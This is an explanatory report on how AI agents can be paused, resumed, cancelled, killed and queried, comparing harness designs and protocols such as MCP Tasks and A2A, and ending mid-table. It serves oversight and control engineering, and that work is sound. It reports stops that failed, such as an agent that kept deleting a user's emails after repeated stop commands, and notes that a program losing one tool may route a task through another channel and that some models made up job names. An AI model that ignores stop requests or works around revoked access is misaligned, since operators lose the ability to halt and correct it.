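# Standard calls for pausing, resuming, stopping and querying AI agents, and tests that agents honour them

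## What an AI agent is made of and where a stop can act

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model itself only produces text. The program, which engineers call the harness, sends the model each request, runs the commands and queries it returns, checks permissions and records what happened. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, look after servers and make payments. The people responsible for an agent need to be able to check what it is doing and to pause, resume and stop it, and the software that hosts agents increasingly offers common calls for these actions.

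The effect of a stop call depends on which part of the agent it reaches. The harness and the model normally run on different firms' servers, as the legal scholar Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026). The agent's payments and emails usually end up on machines that belong to neither firm. A stop at one of these places can leave the others working.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other harnesses follow much the same cycle:

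1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the conversation so far and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model and receives a reply.
3. The reply is either a plain-text answer or contains one or more tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that the harness run a particular command, query or other action.
4. The harness checks whether each call may run, runs the permitted ones and collects their output.
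5. It adds the output to the prompt and returns to the second step. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool calls.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for the company's agent toolkit, gives an example in which a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model's first reply requests the test command, and the harness runs it and returns three failures. The second reply requests two files. The third requests an edit to one of them and another test run, and the tests pass. The fourth is plain text, which ends the loop.

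Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, so the model's servers do not need to store the job's state between requests. The harness keeps its own record of the job. Stopping the harness's requests therefore ends the agent's planning completely, and the harness can resume the job later if it has kept the record.

The model also cannot carry out actions itself. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of 30 design decisions drawn mostly from building one harness, treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". Perez likewise says that text in which a model objects to its own shutdown has no effect until the harness executes it.

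OpenAI uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls, while Anthropic's toolkit uses it for a single pass through the loop. An instruction to "stop at the end of the turn" could therefore take effect in a few seconds or only when the whole job is done. Joshi calls one request to the model, plus the tool runs that follow it, a "step", which is less ambiguous.

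Anthropic's toolkit lets a developer cap the number of tool-using turns or the money spent. With a cap of two turns, the test-fixing job would have ended before the edit. Neither cap is set by default, so the loop normally runs until the model produces a reply without tool calls.

### Why stopping became pressing

Agents can now take on long jobs. A request to rework one module of a program and update its tests can lead to dozens of tool calls, according to the documentation for Anthropic's toolkit, and an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports from evaluations of public models that the capabilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

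Data on actual running times are scarcer. In February 2026 Anthropic published figures for Claude Code, its coding agent. The median turn, here meaning a whole stretch of work, lasted around 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous October. So most runs are short, and the runs of many hours that worry people are rare. But the longest runs were quickly getting longer, and these figures predate most of the past year's progress.

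Long runs matter more when the agent can do damage. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, observes that agents now log in to servers and query databases with the same credentials as a person, often for minutes at a time with nobody watching each step. On the server, the agent's access is indistinguishable from that of the person whose key it is using.

Some stops have already failed in public. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of several hundred failures, includes an alignment director at Meta whose agent began mass-deleting her Gmail inbox. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but the deletions continued until she got to her computer and ended the process there. By then, more than 200 emails were permanently lost. In another case, an Australian telecommunications firm's bot kept sending out field technicians in error while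 staff tried to stop it. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had to shut out OpenAI test agents without knowing whose they were.

### A refund in flight

A hypothetical retailer runs an agent overnight to process the day's returned goods. The agent has one task, meaning a piece of work with an identifier and a recorded state such as "working" or "completed". For each order, it reads the order record, works out what the customer is owed and calls a refund tool, which sends a request to an outside payment service. It then passes the customer's details to a helper agent, which has its own loop and writes and sends an email.

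Shortly after 2 a.m., an operator notices that the amounts are wrong and presses Stop. The retailer's server has just sent the refund request for order 58 and has not received a reply. The helper is partway through a batch of emails.

An agent's effects are the changes it makes outside itself, such as issuing a refund or sending an email. Reading an order is not an effect because it changes nothing outside the agent. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) calls the moment an effect becomes real its commit point, after which the tool cannot take the effect back by itself. An email reaches its commit point when the tool hands the message off for delivery, and a payment reaches it with the request that captures the money. Any earlier step, such as calculating the amount or waiting for someone's approval, can be abandoned without changing anything outside the agent.

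An effect past its commit point may still be repairable. The retailer can charge a customer again, or send an apology. But each repair is a new effect that somebody has to decide on, and it can also go wrong.

To refund order 58, the harness starts the refund tool, the tool sends a request to the payment service, and the service accepts it and replies. The operator's Stop arrived after the tool sent the request but before a reply came back. The retailer cannot tell whether the service has accepted the request, because a lost request and a slow reply look identical from the retailer's side.

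### Five places where a stop can act

A cooperative stop works only if the agent or its software acts on the request. An enforced stop takes away the agent's means to act, whatever the agent does. Munirathinam's examples of enforcement are killing a process, revoking a credential and cutting a network connection. The table applies both kinds of stop to the retailer's agent.

| Where the stop acts | What it can halt | What it cannot halt | Refund for order 58 |
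|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own decision | Later tool calls, if the model complies | Tools already running | Goes ahead |
| The harness loop | New model requests and new tool calls | Tools already running; helpers that the stop does not reach | Goes ahead, but order 59 is safe |
| The running tool process | The command or script itself | Requests that have left the machine | Goes ahead, and the answer may get lost |
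| Credentials and network | New requests that need that key or connection | Requests the service has accepted; work through other keys | Fails only if the service has not yet accepted it |
| The outside service | Operations the service still holds as pending | The agent, the helper and work at other services | Possibly still cancellable |

A stop sent to the model is text that the model cannot read until the harness includes it in a prompt. A message that arrives during a ten-minute command may therefore wait ten minutes. Perez writes that even then, an instruction is only another consideration that the model weighs. But this kind of stop lets the model finish tidily. Under Munirathinam's proposed halt signal, an agent must issue no further commands except the minimal step that leaves things safe, and then report what it did.

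The harness is ordinary software, so a stop there depends on where the programmer put the check, not on the model. Joshi compares checking once per step with checking before every tool start and every model request. Checking once per step adds less overhead but can let a tool start after the stop. If one reply contains five refund calls and Stop arrives during the second, a harness that checks once per step will still issue the other three. Joshi also requires the harness to withdraw any open approval request, since otherwise a late click on "Allow" runs the action after the stop. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) goes further and marks seven points along the loop where a policy engine must be able to interrupt. Its hardest implementation problem is clean rollback once an action has had side effects.

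A harness stop is enforced on the model, because no reply the model produces can restart the loop, but it is cooperative for an outside party who can only send the harness a request.

Whether cancelling an agent's run stops a tool that is already running can depend on how the programmer wrote the tool. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing failures in groups of agents, compares how several agent frameworks handle cancellation. In version 0.24.0 of OpenAI's Agents SDK, cancelling a run stops asynchronous tools at their next "await", a marked point where the tool hands control back to the program while it waits for something. Synchronous tools have no such points, so cancellation does not stop them. If the retailer's refund tool is synchronous, it will keep running after the agent's run is cancelled. Killing the tool's operating-system process is more reliable, but it can leave work half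 done.

Revoking the payment key works even if the harness has a fault or the model ignores every instruction. Perez warns that a program which loses one tool may retry, substitute another or route the task through a different channel, so the revocation has to cover every way the agent can make a payment. Without the key, the retailer's software can also no longer check with the payment service what happened to order 58. If the agent borrowed an employee's credentials, revoking them locks out the employee too. Practitioners in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommend giving each agent its own identity, permissions for its task only, and credentials that expire automatically.

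Perez also lists the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them and the electricity supply as places where a stop can act. The retailer controls none of these unless it hosts the model itself. They also suit this case poorly, because cutting the power may corrupt the logs that would show which refunds went out, and it doesn't reverse those refunds. Perez calls effects already produced outside the agent the "blind spot" of stopping, because no interruption at any site undoes them. This is true of the delivered emails but slightly too pessimistic for a payment service that keeps refunds pending for a while, since an operator who reaches the service in time may still cancel one.

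### What the operator does not yet know

When the operator's screen reads "stopped", the refund for order 58 may or may not have gone out. Only the payment service's records can settle that, so a person or program has to check them before anyone tells the customer anything.

The helper may still be running, because it has its own loop. A stop that ends the first agent's loop reaches the helper only if the harness passes it on. *Airlock* reports that in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel 1.45.0, agents that had already received their messages continue after a cancellation. Such a helper would keep telling customers about refunds in the wrong amount.

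A status line can also report that a command has stopped when it is still running. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command, and the result "aborted before completion" appeared at once. The command kept running and finished its side effect, and about 30 seconds later the program exited with the code for success. This happened in all three runs. The evidence comes from one mode of one harness, which Joshi also built.

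The last question is whether the work may resume, and from where. If the harness recorded order 58 as "did not run", the history will show its refund as unpaid and the model will call for it again, so the customer may get the money twice. Joshi's rule for work interrupted by a crash would help here. The record should give the outcome as unknown, to be checked before the refund is repeated, or the harness should refuse to continue until a person has resolved it.

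## What status, pause, resume, cancel and kill each mean

Vendors use "pause" for several different operations. Hatchet's *Pausing Workflows*, a manual page for a service that runs background jobs, describes blocking new runs of a job while current runs continue. Buildkite's *Pausing and resuming individual agents* covers "agents" that are programs for building and testing software, and a paused agent keeps running but receives no new jobs. Temporal's *Workflow Pause*, the manual for a system that runs long business processes, describes halting the progress of one run. If the retailer's refund job had Hatchet's kind of Pause button, pressing it at 2 a.m. would block tomorrow night's run while tonight's wrong refunds kept going out.

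So an operator can't learn much about a call from the name on its button. To use the call safely, the operator needs to know when it works, which state it leads to, what it leaves intact and whether it can be reversed.

### The calls and the states they lead to

A task starts as "working". It moves to "waiting for input" when the agent has asked a question and cannot continue without the answer, and to "paused" when someone halts it intending to continue later. It ends as "completed", "failed", "cancelled" or "killed", which are terminal states that a task cannot leave. Two short-lived states, "pausing" and "cancelling", cover the time between a request and its effect.

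The definitions below combine distinctions from several older and newer systems.

| Call | When it works | State it leads to | What survives | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Always | No change | Everything | None needed |
| Pause | Working or waiting for input | Pausing, then paused | The task, its history and its remaining steps | Resume |
| Resume | Pausing or paused | The state before the pause | The same task under the same identifier | Pause again, though effects produced since then remain |
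| Cancel | Any state that is not terminal | Cancelling, then cancelled | The record, including what any cleanup did | None; the work needs a new task |
| Kill | Any state that is not terminal, including cancelling | Killed | Only what the harness had already saved | None; the work needs a new task |

The example code for MoFA, an agent framework, accepts a pause only while the agent is executing and a resume only while it is paused, and otherwise returns an error. In a system with a separate waiting state, this rule would prevent an operator from pausing an agent that has just asked for approval, so the agent would start again as soon as someone clicked "Allow".

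A status call returns information that is only as recent as the agent's last save. In CodeSignal's *Pausing and Resuming Agents Through API Calls*, a programming lesson, the agent saves its progress after each step, so a status call during a ten-minute command could return information that is almost ten minutes old. A useful reply would include the time of the last save and any stop request that has not yet taken effect. It also helps to know who made the request. Temporal, for example, records who paused a run and why.

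### Requests that the agent can refuse

Operating systems have long distinguished asking a program to stop from forcing it to. Unix systems do this for both ending and pausing a program, using signals, which are short notices sent to a running program. According to the Linux manual page *signal(7)*, a program can catch SIGTERM, the ordinary request to end, and run its own code in response, or ignore it. No program can catch, block or ignore SIGKILL, which ends it, or SIGSTOP, which pauses it until another signal, SIGCONT, lets it continue. A program can catch SIGTSTP, a pause signal that a user sends from the keyboard.

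The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an industry body, made a similar distinction for software agents in its agent management specification (FIPA, 2001). "Quit" asks an agent to end gracefully. The agent can ignore it, but the platform's management system may then enforce it. "Destroy" ends the agent by force. Only the management system can issue it, and the agent cannot ignore it.

In SARL, a programming language for agents, by contrast, one agent cannot stop another, because the target must be able to accept or reject the request. This may suit a system whose agents belong to different owners, but an operator facing a runaway agent would have to bypass the language and kill the operating-system process.

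Cancel and kill in the table correspond roughly to FIPA's "quit" and "destroy". Temporal's *Cancellation and termination* explains that a cancellation reaches the run's own code, which can release resources, undo earlier steps and notify other systems before closing. A termination closes the run at once without notifying its code. Elsewhere, Temporal compares cancellation to sending SIGTERM and advises terminating a run only if it is stuck.

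An operator needs both cancel and kill because the fault that makes a stop necessary may also prevent a graceful stop. A reply in the Temporal user forum thread *Terminate workflow if cancelation failed* gives the example of a run that cannot process a cancellation because an error has left its code unable to execute. Temporal has no single call that tries cancellation first and then terminates, so developers who want that sequence have to write it.

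An agent that obeys a cancel may still cause new effects while it cleans up. If the refund agent had reserved replacement goods for a customer, its cleanup might release them a few seconds after the operator pressed Cancel. Someone reading the log must be able to distinguish this from an agent that carried on with its task. The harness can mark cleanup actions as such. Another option is to keep them few, as Munirathinam's halt signal does by allowing only the minimal step that leaves things safe.

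Machine builders classify stops by what happens to the power. In its standard 60204-1, IEC (2016), the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines three categories:

- Category 0 removes power from the moving parts immediately.
- Category 1 halts the machine under control, then removes the power.
- Category 2 halts it under control and leaves the power on.

The nearest equivalents of stop categories 0, 1 and 2 for an agent are a kill, a cancel followed by revoking its credentials, and a pause. In Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a category 2 stop maintains the robot arm's trajectory, much as a pause keeps an agent's remaining steps. The comparison is imperfect because a cooperative cancel works only if the agent complies, and a "controlled" stop on a machine has no such dependence.

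The IEC standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, except on machines where removing power would create additional risks. On those machines, the equipment must monitor the standstill and cut the power if the standstill fails. By this standard, pausing an agent while it still holds a working payment key is not an emergency stop.

Two of the standard's other rules would also suit agents. Stop functions override start functions, so if Cancel and Resume arrive together, Cancel should take precedence. Resetting an emergency stop must only permit a restart, not trigger one. An agent platform would break this rule if it restarted every halted task as soon as somebody lifted an emergency halt.

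### How a cooperative pause works

CodeSignal's lesson builds a pause from a status field in a database:

1. The pause call changes the task's status from "running" to "paused".
2. The agent finishes its current step.
3. A function that runs after every step reads the status field.
4. If it finds "paused", it saves the agent's progress and leaves that status in place.
5. The loop continues only while the status is "running", so it exits before the next step.

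The agent checks the status field between steps, so a pause never interrupts a step halfway and the saved state is consistent. To resume, the harness loads that state, sets the status back to "running" and starts the loop again.

This design has two weaknesses. First, the field reads "paused" from the moment of the request, while the agent may still be working, which is why a separate "pausing" state is needed. Temporal's manual lists a related limitation of Workflow Pause, which doesn't indicate when all the work in progress has finished. Second, when CodeSignal's function finds no pause request, it writes all the fields back, including the status. If a pause arrives between the read and the write, the function could overwrite it with "running", losing the request. The database can prevent this by treating the read and the write as one operation.

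A safe point is a place in the loop where the agent can halt without leaving anything half done. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*, the guide to the Eino agent framework, describes one safe point after the model finishes its reply and another after all current tool calls finish. Waiting for the tool calls ensures that their side effects are complete, but the operator doesn't want that when the pending calls would issue incorrect refunds.

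The delay between a pause request and the pause depends mostly on how much of the current step remains. Suppose a tool call starts at 02:00 and takes ten minutes, and the operator presses Pause at 02:03. The harness next reads the flag at 02:10, so the pause takes effect seven minutes after the request. In general, if a step lasts L minutes and the request arrives t minutes into it, the delay is at least L − t. Saving the state adds a little more.

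If requests arrive at random moments, the average delay for a ten-minute step is five minutes. When steps vary in length, the average delay over a whole run is more than half the average step, because a request is more likely to land in a long step than a short one. If an agent alternates ten-minute tool calls with 15-second model calls and checks the flag after each, 98% of requests will land in a tool call. The average delay is then (600² + 15²) ÷ (2 × 615), or 293 seconds, while half the average step is only about 154 seconds.

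The programmer can shorten the delay by adding checks inside the step. In Temporal, a long step can send a periodic "heartbeat" to the server, and Temporal's *Activity Operations* explains that pausing such a step interrupts it at its next heartbeat. With a heartbeat every 30 seconds, the pause at 02:03 would take effect by 02:03:30. Cancellation works the same way, and a step that never sends a heartbeat runs to completion despite either request. The checks create more work, because a step that stops partway must either save its progress or start again from the beginning.

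A safe point may never arrive if a tool or model request hangs, so CloudWeGo recommends a time limit, after which the cancellation becomes immediate. With the five-second limit in its example, a cancel request at 02:03:00 would interrupt the agent at 02:03:05, whatever it was doing. The delay is predictable, but the operator may have to deal with half-finished work. If the developer has set up storage for checkpoints, which are saved copies of a run's state, Eino can continue a "cancelled" run at the next start, which makes the cancellation a pause by the table's definitions.

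Freezing or ending work by force can damage shared data or block other work. Java once let programmers do this to a thread, one of several strands of work that share a program's memory, but later removed the ability. *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* explains why. A forced stop released the thread's locks partway through a change, so other threads could use damaged data, and the errors might appear hours or days later. A forced suspension kept the locks, so anything that needed them froze too. The document recommends a flag that the thread checks regularly. The argument about damaged memory is weaker for an agent that runs in its own process, since killing the process also removes its memory, but it still applies to files and databases that the agent shares with other programs.

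### Waiting, timing out, retiring and undoing

A paused agent and one waiting for input can look identical on a screen because neither is doing anything. An answer should restart the waiting agent, but only a resume should restart the paused one. FIPA lets only the agent put itself into the waiting state, whereas either the agent or the platform can suspend it.

A task can be paused and waiting for an answer at the same time. Suppose the refund agent asks for approval of an unusually large payment, and the operator pauses the task before anyone replies. If a colleague then clicks "Allow", the harness should store the answer and leave the task paused. FIPA's platform similarly holds or forwards messages for a suspended agent. But FIPA allows an agent only one state at a time, so a harness built that way must also record that the task was waiting before the pause. Otherwise, Resume could let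 the task continue before anyone has answered the question.

A timeout is a time limit that somebody set in advance, and it takes effect without anyone looking at the situation. It can turn a pause into a permanent stop. Temporal warns that a run's timeouts keep counting while the run is paused. If the refund task has a four-hour limit and started at 1 a.m., it will expire at 5 a.m. even if the operator paused it at 2:10 to wait for the accounts team. A timeout in the program that made a request instead ends that program's wait for a reply and may leave the task running.

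IEC machinery rules require a machine to stop automatically if its wireless controller loses the ability to control it for longer than a period set by a risk assessment. Restoring the link must not restart the machine. An agent could follow the same rule by pausing when it has lost contact with its operator's console for too long.

Stopping a task is also different from retiring the agent. MoFA has an "interrupt" call that halts the current work and a separate "shutdown" call that closes connections and releases resources. When a cloud machine is set to shut down as soon as its agent exits, Buildkite suggests pausing the agent instead of stopping it, so that staff can investigate problems on the machine. Pausing would also be useful after an incident with an AI agent, because the files on its machine may be the best evidence of what it did.

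Neither call necessarily affects whatever starts the tasks. In Temporal, for example, pausing a run does not pause the schedule that launches it. The paused run still counts as active, so whether tomorrow's refund run starts depends on the schedule's setting for overlapping runs, which the operator may never have seen.

Stopping an agent prevents later effects, but undoing earlier ones requires new actions. *Planarian* (2026) describes an agent runtime with "snapshot" and "rollback" operations. Snapshot saves the files and processes on the agent's own machine and records a compensating action for each change the agent makes at an outside service. Rollback restores the local state and then runs the compensating actions. For order 58, a rollback might charge the customer again. The method works only for effects that some action can reverse, so it can't undo the emails.

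### Hard cases

A database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect all together or not at all, and the database usually locks the affected records until the transaction ends. Suppose the refund tool has opened a transaction on order 58 when the operator freezes its process with SIGSTOP. The locks stay in place, so nobody else can change that record. If the operator tries to correct the amount before resuming the process, the correction is blocked by a lock that the process can't release until it resumes. The Java document describes the same deadlock between threads.

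A cooperative pause avoids this if the transaction starts and ends inside one tool call. If the agent opens the transaction in one call and commits it in a later one, the gap between the calls is not a safe point to pause, and the harness needs that information. Killing the tool can work better than freezing it here, because a database normally discards an unfinished transaction when the connection closes.

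Resuming is harder when the outside world has changed. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examines 12 systems that save and restore agents. A checkpoint of the state that the framework manages saves the conversation and the agent's progress, task outputs, memory and pending steps. It leaves out workspace files and the state of running programs, and it can't preserve the state of outside services. If the retailer pauses the agent at 2:10 and an employee refunds order 61 by hand at 8:00, the saved conversation will still show order 61 as not refunded when the agent resumes at 9:00. The harness should make the agent reread the orders before it pays anyone.

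Permissions can go out of date in the same way. When the runtime in *Agent libOS* (2026) copies a task from a checkpoint, it checks current permissions and drops any that have expired or been revoked, so an old checkpoint can't restore a payment key that the operator has withdrawn. There is less agreement about whether work the agent had already finished runs again. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, found incompatible rules for this in the documentation of three frameworks.

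Going back to an earlier checkpoint is riskier than continuing from the latest one. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval, chooses a supplier and authorises payment. It then returns to the checkpoint to compare another supplier. The restored state contains neither the approval nor the payment, so the agent may ask for a second approval or continue with the second supplier even though it has already authorised payment to the first.

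Their solution is a record that the agent cannot alter and that survives the restore. As well as listing past calls and approvals, the record must link each call to the action it refers to. Without these links, the runtime can't determine whether a repeated request to "approve purchase 42" should reuse the old approval or needs a new one. Zheng and colleagues prove that two records with the same calls, actions and approvals can require opposite decisions if their links differ.

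Cancelling a paused task can fail because a paused task isn't checking any flags. In Java, a suspended thread stays suspended when its stop flag changes, so the program must also wake it to let it exit. In CodeSignal's design, the loop has already ended, so no code is left running to check for the cancel. The harness has to change the record itself and do any cleanup separately.

Finally, a cancel may arrive just as the task finishes. The harness has to order the two events, and whichever is recorded first should determine the terminal state. Eino's cancel call reports whether the cancellation succeeded, became immediate after the time limit, or came too late because the agent had already finished. MoFA's example is less helpful because it returns "ignored" for any agent that isn't executing, which the documentation defines as meaning that the agent cannot be interrupted. An operator who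 gets this reply can't tell whether the agent has finished or can't be interrupted.

If the cancel is recorded before the task's completion, the task's status will be "cancelled" even if the last refund went out a moment earlier. A cancelled task may therefore have issued any number of its refunds, from none to all.

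## What agent protocols have standardised, and why they agree

The retailer might rent the refund tool in its refund run from a payments company and the helper agent from another vendor. The operator's Stop message then has to travel between programs that different companies built, and every program has to recognise it. A protocol is a published set of such messages, with rules for sending and answering them.

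Four protocols cover different connections between an agent and other software:

- The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent's harness to tools. The harness is the client, which makes requests, and the tool sits behind a server, which answers them.
- Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another.
- The Agent Client Protocol connects a code editor to a coding agent.
- AG-UI connects an agent to the application in which a person uses it.

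### The calls and states side by side

In an ordinary tool call under MCP's version of 28 July 2026, the client waits for the answer. The Tasks extension (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026, *Tasks Extension*) also lets the server reply at once with a task identifier, and the client collects the result later.

| | MCP, ordinary call | MCP Tasks | A2A 1.0 | Agent Client Protocol | AG-UI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
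| Identifier | Request ID | Task ID | Task ID | Session ID | Run ID |
| Status | Optional progress notices | `tasks/get` | `GetTask` | Updates from the agent | Events from the agent |
| Cancel | A notice, or closing the connection | `tasks/cancel` | `CancelTask` | `session/cancel` | The client drops its request |
| Reply to a cancel | None | Empty acknowledgement | The updated task, or an error | "Cancelled", as the answer to the original prompt | None |
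| Waiting for a person | "Input required" reply | "Input required" state | "Input required" and "auth required" states | Open permission request | The run ends with an interrupt, and the answer starts a new run |
| How work ends | Result or error | Completed, failed or cancelled | Completed, failed, canceled or rejected | A stop reason | A "finished" or "error" event |
| Pause that the operator starts | None | None | None | None | None |

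MCP Tasks and A2A are the most similar. Both give each piece of work an identifier, a status query, a cancel call, a state for waiting on input and a set of terminal states. The Agent Client Protocol and AG-UI rely more on a live connection, over which the agent reports its progress.

Calls with similar names differ in some ways that matter to an operator. A2A has a call that lists a caller's tasks, but MCP no longer does. Chang and McCaffrey explain that many MCP servers can't tell which tasks belong to which caller, so a list could expose one customer's work to another. They recommend that clients save their task IDs in durable storage. If the retailer's harness crashes before saving them, the operator can't find out from the payments company's server which tasks are still running, and can't cancel a task without its ID.

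In MCP Tasks, "completed" includes cases where a tool ran and reported an error, while "failed" covers only faults in the protocol's messages. If the payment service turns down the refund for order 58, the task may still end as "completed". The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* specification of November 2025, an experimental version that the extension replaced, put tool errors under "failed". After an upgrade, an operator whose console shows every completed task in green could therefore mistake a tool error for a success.

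The protocols also differ in how they handle a request to cancel a task that has already finished. Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026) explains that A2A returns a `TaskNotCancelableError`. The November 2025 version of MCP Tasks also required an error, but the July 2026 version lists none for this case, so a late request can get the same empty reply as one that arrives in time. According to Redpanda's manual page *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel*, its command-line tool, which uses A2A, instead returns the finished task's state unchanged.

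A default in A2A can also prevent a Stop button from working. Ghumare notes that, by default, the call that sends work to an agent does not return until the task has ended or needs input. A harness that uses this default may therefore have no task ID to cancel while the agent is working. The developer can avoid this by asking for an immediate return or using the streaming version of the call, which sends the task object first.

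### Only the agent can start a wait

None of the four protocols lets an operator pause a running task and resume it later. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for A2A's version 1 interface, lists 11 calls, which send messages; read, list, follow and cancel tasks; manage notifications; and fetch an agent's description. MCP Tasks has three calls, which check a task's status, cancel it, and deliver answers the server has requested (`tasks/update`).

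Only the side doing the work can put a task into the "input required" state. AG-UI's interrupts have the same limitation. The agent raises one when it needs a decision, and the person answers.

An operator who wants a pause has to improvise one. The harness can stop making new calls, as in the cooperative pause described earlier, but tasks already running on another company's server will continue. If the remote agent has asked a question, the operator can delay the answer, though this may not hold the task for long. An MCP task can have a time to live, after which the server may mark it as failed and delete it. *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) uses a time to live of five minutes in its demonstration. With the same setting, a refund task created at 2:10 could expire at 2:15, hours before the accounts team arrives.

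The remaining option is to cancel the task and start another, which loses the progress unless the server saved it somewhere else.

Neither the original Tasks proposal nor its 2026 replacement explains why there is no pause call. A likely reason in MCP's case is that the agent's loop runs on the client's side, where the harness can pause it without the protocol. That reason is less convincing for A2A, where the remote party is an agent with its own loop and may work for hours.

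The protocols also lack a forced stop, which FIPA calls "destroy". A2A and MCP Tasks have standardised something close to FIPA's "quit" and left forced stops to whoever runs the server.

### Why the protocols agree

The best-documented reason is that work started to outlast the connection over which it was requested. *Tasks* (Bansal and Chang, 2025), the original proposal for tasks in MCP, explains that a client that lost touch with a tool call previously had no way to check whether the server was still working on it. If the result was lost, the client had to call the tool again. Repeating the call wastes hours if the tool runs a long analysis, and could pay a customer twice if it issues refunds.

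Their examples come from Amazon and its customers. Analyses of molecules and drug interactions took several hours, and upgrades of old code took minutes to hours. Running a full test suite in a single call would have taken hours, and one end of the connection would have timed out.

Some developers had worked around the problem by splitting a slow tool into separate tools for starting the job, checking on it and fetching the result. This relied on the model to keep checking, which Bansal and Chang call expensive and unreliable. One team found that its model made up job names. In another case, a model checked once, reported that it was waiting, and ended its turn, so nothing happened until the user wrote again. With a standard status call, ordinary software can do the checking instead of the model.

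That accounts for the identifier and the status query. The protocols probably also have similar calls because their designers copied the same kind of older system, which runs jobs in the background. Bansal and Chang wanted MCP servers to be thin wrappers around services such as AWS Step Functions, which already record the state and results of each job. Chang and McCaffrey defend one of their rules by pointing to how interfaces for long-running operations usually work.

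Direct borrowing may also explain some of the agreement. The 2025 proposal used the states "submitted", "working", "input_required", "completed", "failed" and "cancelled". A2A already had states with almost the same names, though the proposal doesn't mention A2A.

The protocols also agree because callers can't see inside another vendor's agent. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles, meaning that agents work together without sharing their plans, reasoning or tools. According to Ghumare, the caller gets a description of the agent, a task ID and the states the task passes through. The caller can't inspect or kill the remote process, so it needs a small public summary of the work and can only ask for a stop.

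The evidence that human approval was a reason for having tasks is more mixed. A2A's specification lists "human-in-the-loop" interactions among the things it was designed for. The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* page, an overview of the extension, gives human approvals as an example of work that takes too long for an ordinary call. But the motivation section of Bansal and Chang's proposal is about slow computation and lost results, not approval. The proposal did include a waiting state, so approval still affected the design.

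Spending limits have the weakest support. Bansal and Chang worry about the cost of having a model check on a job repeatedly, but they don't propose a budget or a call that stops work when the money runs out. The Agent Client Protocol comes closer, because an agent can report to the editor that it stopped after reaching a maximum number of tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) or model requests. However, these stop reasons don't let the editor set the limit.

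Shared governance came too late to explain the agreement between A2A and MCP. According to Ghumare, A2A's version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026, and the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August. MCP's Tasks extension shipped three weeks earlier. A more plausible explanation is that some of the same organisations took part in both projects. Amazon's cloud business was a founding organisation when Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and the Tasks proposal from a few months later is full of Amazon's use cases.

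However, governance has reduced the number of competing designs. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (separate from the Agent Client Protocol, which has the same initials) merged into A2A in August 2025. A common foundation may also make it easier to keep MCP and A2A aligned.

### What a server promises when it receives a cancel

In protocol specifications, the capitalised words MUST, SHOULD and MAY have fixed meanings. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may depart from for a good reason, and MAY marks a free choice. What a cancel call guarantees depends on which of these words the specification applies to stopping.

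The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* page sets the rules for cancelling ordinary MCP calls. When the client reaches the server over the web, it cancels a request by closing the connection that would carry the reply, and the server MUST treat that as a cancellation. When the server runs as a local program, the client MUST send a short notice with the request's ID, and may add a reason.

A server that receives a cancellation SHOULD stop processing the request, free the resources it was using and send no response. It MAY ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or cannot cancel it.

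The server sends no reply to the cancellation in any of these cases. If the work couldn't be cancelled, a normal response may arrive later, and the client SHOULD ignore it. This rule keeps an unwanted answer from confusing the program, but the late response may be the retailer's only confirmation of the refund for order 58. A careful harness would log the response but keep it out of the agent's conversation. If the client cancelled by closing a web connection, the response cannot arrive.

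Under the Tasks extension, the server MUST acknowledge a valid `tasks/cancel` request, but Chang and McCaffrey write, "A server is not obligated to actually stop the work". After the acknowledgement, the task may stay in the "working" state or end as "completed" or "failed", and the server may never move it to "cancelled".

Under A2A's similar wording, the server will attempt to cancel the task, but success is not guaranteed because the task may have already ended or reached a stage where cancellation isn't supported. The reply contains the updated task, so the caller at least sees its state immediately.

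The Agent Client Protocol instead has the agent confirm a cancellation after it has stopped work. When the editor sends a cancel notice, the agent SHOULD stop its model requests and tool calls as soon as possible. Once it has aborted them and sent any remaining updates, it MUST answer the original prompt with the stop reason "cancelled". The editor MUST also answer any open permission request as cancelled, which matches Joshi's rule about withdrawing approval requests.

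This confirmation carries more information than an acknowledgement, because the agent sends it after the work has ended. It suits an editor and an agent that stay connected throughout, often on the same computer, but a client that has disconnected from an hours-long task can't wait for a final reply over that connection. The confirmation depends on the agent following the rule, and it does not cover effects that have already reached an outside service.

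### One cancellation from request to result

Suppose the payments company runs its refund tool as an MCP task and suggests that clients check the status every five seconds. A separate program, called a worker, carries out the refund. The table shows the progress of the refund for order 58.

| Time | What happens | Status on the server |
|---|---|---|
| 02:05:00 | The harness calls the refund tool. The server creates a task and returns its ID. | Working |
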